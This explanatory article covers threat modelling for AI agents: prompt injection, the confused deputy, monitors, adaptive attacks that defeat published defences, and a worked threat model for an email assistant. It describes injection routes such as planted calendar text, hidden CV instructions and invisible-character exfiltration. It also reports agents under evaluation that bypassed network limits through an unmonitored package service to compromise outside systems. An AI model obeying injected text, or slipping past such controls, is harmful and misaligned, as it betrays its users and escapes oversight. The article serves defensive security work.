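# Threat modelling for AI agents: deciding what an agent may read and what it may do

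## How an agent works and what a threat model is

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a set of tools, so it can act and then read the result. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as searching an inbox, fetching a web page or sending an email. Companies build agents to answer mail, book appointments, query databases and write software. An agent usually works with its user's permissions, so it can open and send whatever the user can.

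Much of the text an agent reads comes from other people, and some of them may write it to steer the agent. Anyone securing an agent therefore has to decide what it may read and what it may do, usually starting with a threat model. A threat model is a written statement of what the defender wants to protect and from whom, what the attacker can and cannot do, and which components the defender trusts.

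### The agent loop

The context is all the text the model is given when it chooses its next step. At the start of a run, it contains the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that follows. The model may first retrieve documents or write out its reasoning. It then produces a tool call, which is the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. Software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the context, and the loop begins again.

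Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give a task small enough to follow from end to end. A user asks an assistant with access to an inbox and a calendar to send today's schedule to the user's boss. In the ordinary loop the run goes like this:

1. The model reads the request and produces a call to read today's calendar.
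2. The software runs that call and adds the day's entries to the context.
3. The model reads the longer context and produces a call to send an email, with the boss's address and the schedule as its values.
4. The software sends the email and adds a confirmation, and the model tells the user that the job is done.

The model only produces text and has no direct access to the mailbox. Ordinary software turns some of that text into actions, so a defender can intervene before the software acts.

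Text from outsiders enters at step 2. Anyone who can send the user an invitation can put words in the calendar, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count emails, invitations, images and attachments among the things an attacker could send to such an assistant. All of these are untrusted input, meaning text or data that an attacker in the threat model could have written or altered. By step 3, the model's context contains both the user's request and a stranger's words, and the model uses that context to choose the recipient and body of the email.

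### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which text the model processes contains instructions that the model then follows. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the agent's user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the agent and plants the text in something the agent will read later. For example, a candidate can hide an instruction in a CV, and a recruiter's CV-scoring system may follow it and approve the candidate. Wang and colleagues collected 37 papers on attacks up to October 2025, 17 on direct injection and 20 on indirect injection. They also describe a supply-chain route, through the model's training data or the document store it retrieves from.

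Which kind of attack matters depends on who the user is. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the owner of an email assistant gains nothing by attacking it, because the assistant can do only what the owner can already do. A booking assistant that serves a whole company may need protection from its own users, since one employee might use it to find out a colleague's appointments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues drop the distinction and call all such attacks prompt injection. That term is a fair description of what happens inside the model, but a defender still needs the distinction to say which inputs are untrusted.

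### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases, but the fix for SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection. SQL is the standard language for querying databases. A carelessly written web application builds its SQL command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types SQL can change what the command does. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer sends the database a command with blanks and sends the visitor's text separately to fill them. The database parses the command before filling the blanks, so it never runs the visitor's text as SQL.

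In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that a language model has no such separation between instructions and data. A database treats commands and values differently, but a model only predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can try to detect injected instructions, train the model to give them less weight, or mark which passages are data, and some of this makes attacks harder. But each of these methods tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have, and David C sees a good chance that prompt injection will never have a fix as complete as parameterised queries are for SQL injection.

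Developers wrap each stretch of a model's context in markers that label its source: the developer, the user, a tool, or the model's own earlier reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models represent these labels internally. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each label and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label.

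Ye and colleagues then ran the classifier on an ordinary conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, it gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with no labels and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's words, so how the text sounded mattered more than its label. This result comes from one model, gpt-oss-20b, but they found the same pattern in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose as the classifier showed more confusion about the source, from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest.

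None of this proves that the separation is impossible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several US universities and two security groups, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model. The paper leaves open whether someone could build a practical model that provably keeps instructions and data apart.

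Even a model that did so would solve only part of the problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to handle requests such as replying to a message with whatever information its sender asks for. In that case, the user has told the agent to let an outsider's text determine what it looks up. Similarly, a coding agent has to follow documentation it finds while working. False data can also corrupt the values in a tool call without containing any instruction. So besides recognising an instruction, someone has to determine whose authority it carries.

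### The confused deputy

That question arose in computer security long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. That directory also contained the billing file. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

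The code was correct until the operators added a permission. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the operators who installed it, and had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. A list of forbidden file names would not have solved the problem, because other sensitive files existed and some requests to write in that directory might be legitimate. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer has to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no rights to the billing file cannot provide one for it.

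An email agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has the user's authority over the mailbox, and someone without that authority may get the agent to use it by sending an invitation. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from ASD's ACSC and five other cyber security agencies across Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took those actions.

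Hardy could repair his deputy, but David C thinks nobody can repair a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". This is because the model composes a tool call from the whole context, and nothing in the call records whose words produced it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about data tracking, arguing that when a model combines several sources, the only safe assumption at present is that its output depends on all of them.

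David C therefore advises designers to assume that a successful injection can do whatever an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do, and to focus on fixed, non-AI limits on those tools. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This rule limits a whole agent in roughly the way Hardy's capabilities limited access to a single file.

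### What a threat model states

Rescorla and Korver's *Security Considerations Guidelines* (2003), an internet standards document, defines a threat model as a description of the capabilities an attacker is assumed to have against a resource. *definitions?* (2019), a message to a standards mailing list, quotes this definition. A threat model for an agent needs to describe more than the attacker's capabilities.

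In the email assistant example, the defender wants to protect the confidentiality of the mail and calendar, the user's reputation as a sender, and the user's access to important messages, which an attacker might delete or hide. The attacker is an outsider who can send emails and invitations but cannot log in to the mailbox, rewrite the developer's instructions or alter the software that executes tool calls. The defender trusts the user. Official advice is now to do this kind of exercise before deployment. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports interim guidance from August that tells organisations to threat-model an agent's prompts, tools, networks and reachable services, and not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the guidance also asks them to document which activities are outside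 the agent's scope and which "red lines" it must not cross.

Whether an agent counts as secure can depend on what the attacker can observe, so calling it "secure" means little without describing the attacker. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analyses an agent that may send only replies whose exact wording the user has approved. An attacker who sees only the contents and order of the agent's messages learns nothing from an injection that the agent would not have disclosed anyway. An attacker who can also time the messages learns whether the user's private data matches the approved reply, because the reply goes out one step early when it does.

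The trusted components, or trusted computing base, are the parts that the security argument assumes work correctly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the operating system, the isolation mechanisms and the security policy, but not the model. It treats the model the way an operating system treats any program, as something that may be faulty or hostile and must be prevented from doing much harm. A well-behaved model still reduces how much the other defences have to do, but the security argument must not depend on the model behaving well.

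The list also includes the monitor, ordinary software outside the model that allows or denies each tool call by fixed rules (known in the literature as a reference monitor). In Dongol's example, a user, Alice, asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. If the agent can also fetch web pages, an instruction in the email can make it send the account number out in a web request. This breaks the assumption that a tool for reading pages cannot send data out. A monitor that withdraws the web tool once the agent has read the email denies that request, whatever the email contains.

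The monitor protects only against calls that pass through it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI had restricted the direct network connections of agents under evaluation, but the agents could still reach a shared service for downloading software packages. That service was another confused deputy. It could make internet requests on the agents' behalf, and nobody had put a monitor in front of it. The agents used it to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although no outside attacker was directing them.

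Least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs, limits the damage when something else fails. ASD's ACSC cites two common breaches: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The rule is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. A user gives an agent its task in a sentence and may change it halfway through, which also changes the permissions the agent needs.

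### Two claims about security and usefulness

How much a defender can hope for depends on two claims. One is that securing an agent always makes it somewhat less useful. People often call this "no free lunch", meaning that protection leaves someone with less function, more work or a delay. This informal use is unrelated to the theorem of that name in learning theory, which compares learning algorithms across all possible problems.

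Wang and colleagues give the claim some support. They tested eight defences and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high utility (the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes) and low delay. But eight defences are too few to establish "always". Dongol writes that withdrawing a tool has a downside, but that it doesn't affect the summarising agent, because summarising an email never requires fetching a web page. An agent that had to reply to the email would be unable to do so if the monitor withdrew its sending tool. In both cases somebody has to build and maintain the monitor, so the claim looks stronger for effort than for function.

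The other claim is that narrowing the threat model makes an intractable problem solvable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which more limited agents can do useful work and still resist injection. Dongol's proofs also limit what the attacker can do, for instance by excluding tools whose reply depends on the query, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. Limiting either the agent or the attacker can make a proof possible. But an author can narrow any threat model until the agent passes, most easily by leaving out a real attacker, so narrowing helps a defender only if the model still covers the people who can write to the agent.

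## How far to rely on the model's own resistance

The defender has to decide early whether to treat the language model as a trusted component. If the model reliably refused instructions from outsiders, an email assistant could safely read every message and keep every tool without a monitor, because strangers who wrote to it could not control it. Whether the model can be trusted this way depends on how well it resists deliberate attack and how many attempts the attacker gets.

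### Training, marking and detectors

Developers try to produce this resistance by training the model, marking the untrusted text or adding a detector. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences that cover all three approaches.

Developers can train the model itself to resist injected instructions by giving it tasks with such instructions in the data and training it to carry on with what the user asked. StruQ and MetaSecAlign, two academic defences, take their examples from simple rules and automated attacks, in the hope that the model will also resist attacks it has not seen. Adversarial training includes an attacker that keeps looking for new weaknesses as the model improves. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, a language model it built to attack its other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on that model, describes the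 aim as stronger resistance to malicious instructions without losing the ability to complete legitimate tasks.

Marking changes the text the model reads. Spotlighting uses delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model which passages to focus on. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the model is less likely to lose track of it. Both add little overhead and work with any model, but the model can still ignore the labels.

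A detector is a separate program that reads the text going into the model or coming out of it, and blocks whatever it classifies as an attack. Most of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. Two others rely on something the attacker supposedly does not know. Data Sentinel instructs a test model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from the untrusted text.

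### What adaptive attackers achieved

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. They used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or tunes against the particular defence. Most of the defences had published attack success rates near zero, but their developers had usually measured these using a fixed set of known attacks or general-purpose attack software not adjusted to the defence.

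Every attack followed the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and trying again. There were four versions:

- The gradient attack uses access to the model's internals to calculate which changes to the text would bring the output closer to the attacker's goal. It is unreliable on text, and Nasr and colleagues used it against only one defence.
- The reinforcement learning attack trains an attacker model on its own scores. It ran 32 sessions for each test item, with five tries in each.
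- The search attack has one language model write variations on earlier attempts while another rates them from 1 to 10. It could query the agent up to 800 times.
- The human attack was an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text.

Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to succeed against each of the 12 defences, and the success rate was above 90% for most of them. The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks.

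| Defence | Utility | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON (two runs) | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% |

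PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it reduced the agent's utility by almost half. Marking did not reduce utility, but it gave almost no protection. The trained defences did no better. The success rate of attacks on MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the search, and the attack on StruQ succeeded in every case. MELON depends on an injected instruction having the same effect in both runs, and the search found text for which this was false.

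Stopping every fixed attack turned out to be weak evidence of a model's resistance. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence stopped them all, but the search still succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios. The attacker did have to work harder, needing a median of 58 queries to the first success, compared with 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in each. Part of that advantage came from the number of people trying, but the best single participant still reached 75%. Only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching, and that rate alone would have made the defence look strong.

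Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had reached a similar result in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), bypassing all eight defences they tested with success rates above 50%.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger sending an email may lack. The search attack on the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score, and the competitors could watch the agent work. But anyone can buy a subscription to a commercial assistant and practise on their own copy before writing to someone else's. A defender who assumes a less informed attacker should have a reason to think such practice is impossible.

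### Injection rates for current models

Models have become much harder to inject since those tests. OpenAI measures indirect injection with GPT-Red and reports the share of all attempts that a model resists. That share rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a 3.77% attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which matches the earlier figure. Attacks were therefore about 18 times less likely to succeed against Astra than against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's sibling GPT-6 Sol is weaker and scored 97.13%, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

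Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The broadest recent comparison is *FrontierBreach*, from PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security. It inserts attacks into long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks are modelled on ones that PromptArmor's staff found in real products. *FrontierBreach* reports results at k=5, which appears to mean five runs of each test case.

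| Model | Attacker | What the rate counts | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red | Average over single attempts | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red | Average over single attempts | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Success after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
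| Gemini 4 Carbon | Attacks modelled on real cases | Test cases, k=5 | 2.4% (± 2.2) | PromptArmor |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacks modelled on real cases | Test cases, k=5 | 7.6% (± 3.8) | PromptArmor |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Attacks modelled on real cases | Test cases, k=5 | 10.0% (± 4.2) | PromptArmor |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks modelled on real cases | Test cases, k=5 | 50.0% (± 7.1) | PromptArmor |
| Grok 4.5 | Attacks modelled on real cases | Test cases, k=5 | 91.4% (± 4.0) | PromptArmor |

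GPT-6 Astra appears twice, at 0.21% and 7.6%. The German consultancy ctsd gives a third figure in its article *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), 8.5% of scenarios, but it is hard to use without the number of attempts. An injection rate depends on the attacker and the counting method as well as the model, and OpenAI's test uses the kind of attacker that Astra was trained against. Nasr and colleagues had warned that adversarial training gives meaningful robustness only against the kinds of attack used in training.

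PromptArmor's results are consistent with that warning, but they also show progress. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.3% in PromptArmor's test, so Astra is better by a factor of about four, compared with 18 in OpenAI's own test. Some of the gain therefore seems to carry over to attacks that OpenAI did not write, though the comparison is rough because the two tests count results differently.

The setting matters as much as the model. According to VentureBeat, 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed, while in a graphical interface a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Protections around the model can also account for much of a product's measured resistance to attack. VentureBeat reports that in browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them.

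A model may still be vulnerable even if every attack in a test fails. If 129 independent scenarios produce no successful attack, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. The result puts no bound on the success rate of other kinds of attack. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent that ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded a 0.00% attack success rate. It reports that one expert's targeted attack then worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries.

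### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

An attack success rate of 1% is a realistic example. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports it as Anthropic's result against an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques, and calls it a meaningful risk. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after 299.

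By the same formula, better training raises the number of attempts an attacker needs. At GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate of 3.77%, the chance of at least one success passes 50% on the 19th attempt. At Astra's 0.21%, that takes 330 attempts, and the chance of a success within 100 attempts is only 19%. Needing 330 attempts may make an attacker give up or get noticed if each one is a strange email that has to pass a spam filter, but it may not if each one is a comment on a public web page that the agent reads.

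But attempts are rarely independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the risk when some scenarios are much weaker than others. In an extreme case, a 1% average could mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. A hundred attempts on a randomly chosen scenario would then have only a 1% chance of producing a success. Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, show a milder form of this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Independent attempts would have produced 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

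The formula understates the risk when the attacker learns from failure. The reinforcement learning attack on Data Sentinel began with simple attempts that scored badly, found a few that partly worked, and then improved quickly. But the search attack usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, though Nasr and colleagues suspect that running several searches in parallel would have got further. The defender can also adapt by blocking a sender or retraining the model, but only after noticing the attempts.

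Independence between attempts matters less when the attacker doesn't care which users are compromised. If 100,000 people use the same assistant and each receives one malicious message, a 0.21% success rate means 210 successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If the messages are identical, the actual number may be far from that average, because the same text may work on nearly everyone or on no one.

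### The dispute over trusting the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against treating the model as a trusted component, partly because of the history of image-recognition models. For years, researchers proposed defences for those models, and attackers kept evading them. The paper describes the same pattern with language models, where attackers always seem to succeed "without a substantial increase in attacker effort". It also analyses eleven attacks on agents and AI applications, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code, and finds that in every case the system lacked a restriction on where information could flow. In the ChatGPT attack, an untrusted document or website could plant instructions in the app's long-term memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

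The products in those cases lacked controls that might have stopped the attacks, but the cases don't show what drawbacks the controls would have had. One problem the paper itself lists as unsolved is how to turn a request in ordinary language into a precise set of permissions.

People who favour relying more on the model's own resistance can point to how quickly it is improving. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who was more excited by Opus 5's resistance than by its other scores and called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Hacker News (2026) reports that one class of direct attack, which passes off the attacker's text as the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. This attack exploits the confusion about sources that Ye and colleagues measured, which training evidently reduced.

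This evidence counts against the claim about attacker effort, since an attacker who now needs hundreds of attempts instead of a dozen is working substantially harder. It does not refute the paper's other claim, that persistent attackers eventually get through. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Attackers are also improving, so the low success rates measured with last year's attackers may not last. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presents the company's automated attacker as a way to find weaknesses on a scale that existing testing methods cannot match. In ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, according to The Hacker News, GPT-Red extracted sensitive data in more cases than GPT-5.5 did when prompted to attack.

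The other argument for relying on the model is that outside controls make the agent slower or less useful. Nasr and colleagues left out of their tests any defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because most of their attacks could not have worked against such defences. But they also said that these defences suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce utility. Wang and colleagues' tests of eight defences provide similar evidence.

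But some defences that rely on a model's judgement also greatly reduce utility. Detectors, for example, cut Gemini's from 74% to 39%. Training seems to reduce utility the least. MetaSecAlign, a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, completed 73% of AgentDojo's tasks, while the original completed 57%. Retraining also raised the median number of queries before a successful attack from 14 to 37, but the search still succeeded 96% of the time.

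The two sides are closer in practice than their stated positions suggest. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that a robust model leaves less for other defences to do, and Anthropic puts safeguards around its models. They disagree about what a defender may assume when writing the threat model. The evidence favours treating the model as untrusted whenever a single successful attack would do serious harm, because nobody has shown a model that resists an adaptive attacker with unlimited attempts, and the defender seldom controls how many attempts an outsider gets.

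The model's resistance can still inform an estimate of how often attacks will succeed, provided that the rate is reported with the attacker and the number of attempts. For an assistant that only sorts newsletters into folders, where the user can undo a mistake, a low success rate may be enough protection. For an assistant that can send the contents of a mailbox to any address, the defender should assume, as David C advises, that the injection has worked. Choosing a resistant model is worthwhile in both cases, since the same set of attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against one model and 91.4% against another.

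## Stating assets, attackers and assumptions

If the defender cannot count on the model to refuse, the threat model has to state what a hijacked agent could damage and what would still stop it. It needs seven entries: the task, the assets, the attackers and their goals, what those attackers can write or observe, the trusted components, the exclusions, and the condition that counts as a breach. They belong in this order because each entry depends on the ones before it.

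### Writing the entries in order

A threat model starts with the agent's task because nobody can judge a permission without knowing what it is for. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and propose a fix, but it may not bypass security controls or deploy code to production. If the threat model leaves out the task, the agent's credentials are the only record of what it may do, and every action they allow looks legitimate.

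Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to list assets before they think about attacks. The list should include intangible assets, such as users' trust and the correctness of the agent's actions. Controls based on an incomplete list leave some assets unprotected. If the designers of an email assistant list only the confidentiality of the mail, they might let the assistant write to colleagues without review, since no data would leave the company. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could still use it to ask a colleague, in the user's name, to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. Microsoft also suggests deciding at this stage which actions the system must never take, whatever the benefit.

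A threat model should give each attacker a goal, because people who want different things attack different parts of the system. Someone who plants instructions in a product review may only want a shopping assistant to rank the product higher, and a visitor to a furniture shop's chatbot may only want a screenshot of it insulting the company. Designers who consider only data thieves will miss both, and a filter on outgoing data would stop neither. Some harm has no attacker, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the same prohibitions whether a forbidden action comes from an attacker, a model's error or a model's misaligned objective.

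The next entry lists what each attacker can write and observe. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' case study of an assistant that organises files, the attacker controls filenames as well as contents, so the agent reads untrusted text even when it only lists a folder. Designers who overlook what the attacker can observe will miss leaks that involve no message, such as an image link in a chatbot's reply that sends data to the attacker's server when the image loads. At this stage the list has to be complete, but it doesn't have to rank the inputs.

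If a system relies on a component that nobody has listed as trusted, nobody checks that component. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves most tools and their outputs off its list of trusted components, and treats the model as a possible attacker of the components on the list. The list has to include the rules that the monitor enforces. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its designers exempted one command that could do the same. Data leaked through that exemption even though the approval mechanism worked as designed.

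Every threat model also excludes some attacks, and each exclusion needs a reason that someone else can check. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues trust the leaflets behind a medication chatbot because the pharmaceutical industry is heavily regulated. They consider injection through a furniture shop's own documents unlikely because they assume the shop's chatbot does not search product reviews. If the shop later adds reviews to the search, that reasoning fails, and people are more likely to notice if someone wrote the assumption down. If a threat model lists no exclusions, readers may think the agent is safe against every attack. A sceptical reviewer might read the exclusions first, because leaving out a real attacker can make a weak agent pass.

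The last entry defines a breach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not count a forbidden action as a violation if the monitor blocks it before execution. Without an agreed definition, two testers may report different attack success rates for the same agent because one counts every malicious tool call the model produces and the other counts only completed actions. The definition also has to settle whether an effect counts as a breach if someone could have achieved it honestly. In CV screening, a hidden instruction that raises its author's own ranking has roughly the same effect as a better CV, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that some of their designs allow it. An instruction that discredits other candidates is more clearly a breach, because no honest CV could change how the system reads someone else's.

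### A threat model for an email and calendar assistant

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that might summarise the state of a project from recent emails, tell the user's regular collaborators about a holiday, or reply to a message with the information its sender wants. In the threat model below, the attackers' goals and the main ways they can reach the assistant come from this case study, and the other entries are additions.

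| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Task | The assistant answers the user's questions from their mail and calendar. It sends messages, changes events, and moves or deletes mail when the user asks. It acts on a request inside a message only if the user has told it to deal with that message. |
| Assets | The confidentiality of the mail and calendar. The user's good name as a sender. The user's ability to find their own messages and events. |
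| Attackers and goals | Anyone who can send the user an email or invitation, including colleagues. They may want private information, messages sent in the user's name or containing their own words, or the deletion or hiding of messages. The user is not an attacker, because the assistant can do only what the user can already do. |
| What attackers can write | Text, images and attachments in any number of emails and invitations, including characters that do not show on a screen. Text on web pages that the user may paste into a request. |
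| What attackers can observe | Any message the assistant sends them and when it arrives. Any request to a web server they run. They cannot see the model's context or the logs, but they can practise on their own copy of the assistant. |
| Trusted components | The user's honesty, but not the user's attention. The user's device and the mail server. The developer's standing instructions, the software that executes tool calls, and the monitor with its rules. The model and the results of tool calls are untrusted. |
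| Exclusions | Attackers who have the user's password or control the device or mail server, because they do not need the assistant. Lies in an email that the assistant reports accurately, because the email could deceive the user without the assistant's help. |
| Breach | Private information reaches someone the user did not choose to give it to. A message goes out in the user's name to a recipient, or with a request, that the user did not choose. The assistant deletes, moves or hides something that the user did not ask it to. An attempt that the monitor blocks is not a breach. |

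The entry for trusted components lists the user's honesty and attention separately because a defender may want to rely on the user to approve each message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a vigilant user could approve a reply in which an attacker has made the agent hide private data in invisible characters. Approval protects only against what the user can see, and messages are harder to check on a smartwatch or through a voice interface than at a desk.

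The breach condition is harder to turn into a rule that software can apply. When the assistant emails today's schedule to the user's boss, the email includes event titles, some written by outsiders. Copying those titles is part of the task, but adding an outsider's request that the boss approve a payment is a breach. Both put an outsider's words in the body of the email, so fixing the recipient before the assistant reads the calendar does not solve the problem. The threat model's author has to require a check on the body or list as an exclusion that outsiders can put words in the user's messages.

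A similar difficulty arises when a user asks the agent to reply to a message with whatever the sender wants, because the sender then chooses what information the agent gives out. If the sender openly asks for next year's budget, it is unclear whether sending it is a breach or what the user asked for. The threat model could settle this by requiring users to say what the reply should be about, which would add a few words to each request.

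### When the user may be the attacker

The email assistant has exactly its user's permissions, but a booking assistant may have more than its user. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a customer reserving a table could also try to extract other customers' recorded allergies. For such an assistant, the user counts as a potential attacker, other people's records are assets, and the user's request is untrusted input.

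The simplest remedy is to give the assistant only the access that its current user has. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to leave the assistant just as useful, and it stops a dishonest user from reading or changing anyone else's calendar through the assistant. But it does not prevent attacks by outsiders. A hotel could write its description so that the assistant always books that hotel, picks a more expensive room than the user asked for, or copies the user's personal data into the comments field of the booking.

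The hotel is an awkward attacker because the user wants the agent to read the hotel's description, and the hotel may legitimately try to be chosen. The breach condition for this assistant therefore has to allow persuasion but forbid control. For example, it could allow a description to influence the choice among rooms that meet the user's criteria, but not to change those criteria or what the agent discloses.

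A user can still do harm when the agent's permissions match their own. A furniture shop's chatbot, for example, speaks for the company, which customers cannot do themselves. A customer can therefore use it to embarrass the company even if it cannot access anyone else's orders. The user belongs among the attackers if the agent can do anything for them that they could not do alone.

### How much harm the agent can complete

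A team with several agents also needs to know which could do the most harm. OpenAI offers three measures. The reachable surface is everything the agent could read, use, change or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the controls in force. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can bring about before a person or a separate control must decide whether it may continue.

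OpenAI gives teams a set of questions for estimating these:

- What can the agent read, alter or set in motion?
- Which systems, credentials and outside destinations come within its reach?
- Which outcomes would be irreversible, costly, regulated or hard to detect afterwards?
- Which low-trust inputs can influence its plan or its choice of tools?
- What independent limit still holds if the agent is mistaken or manipulated?

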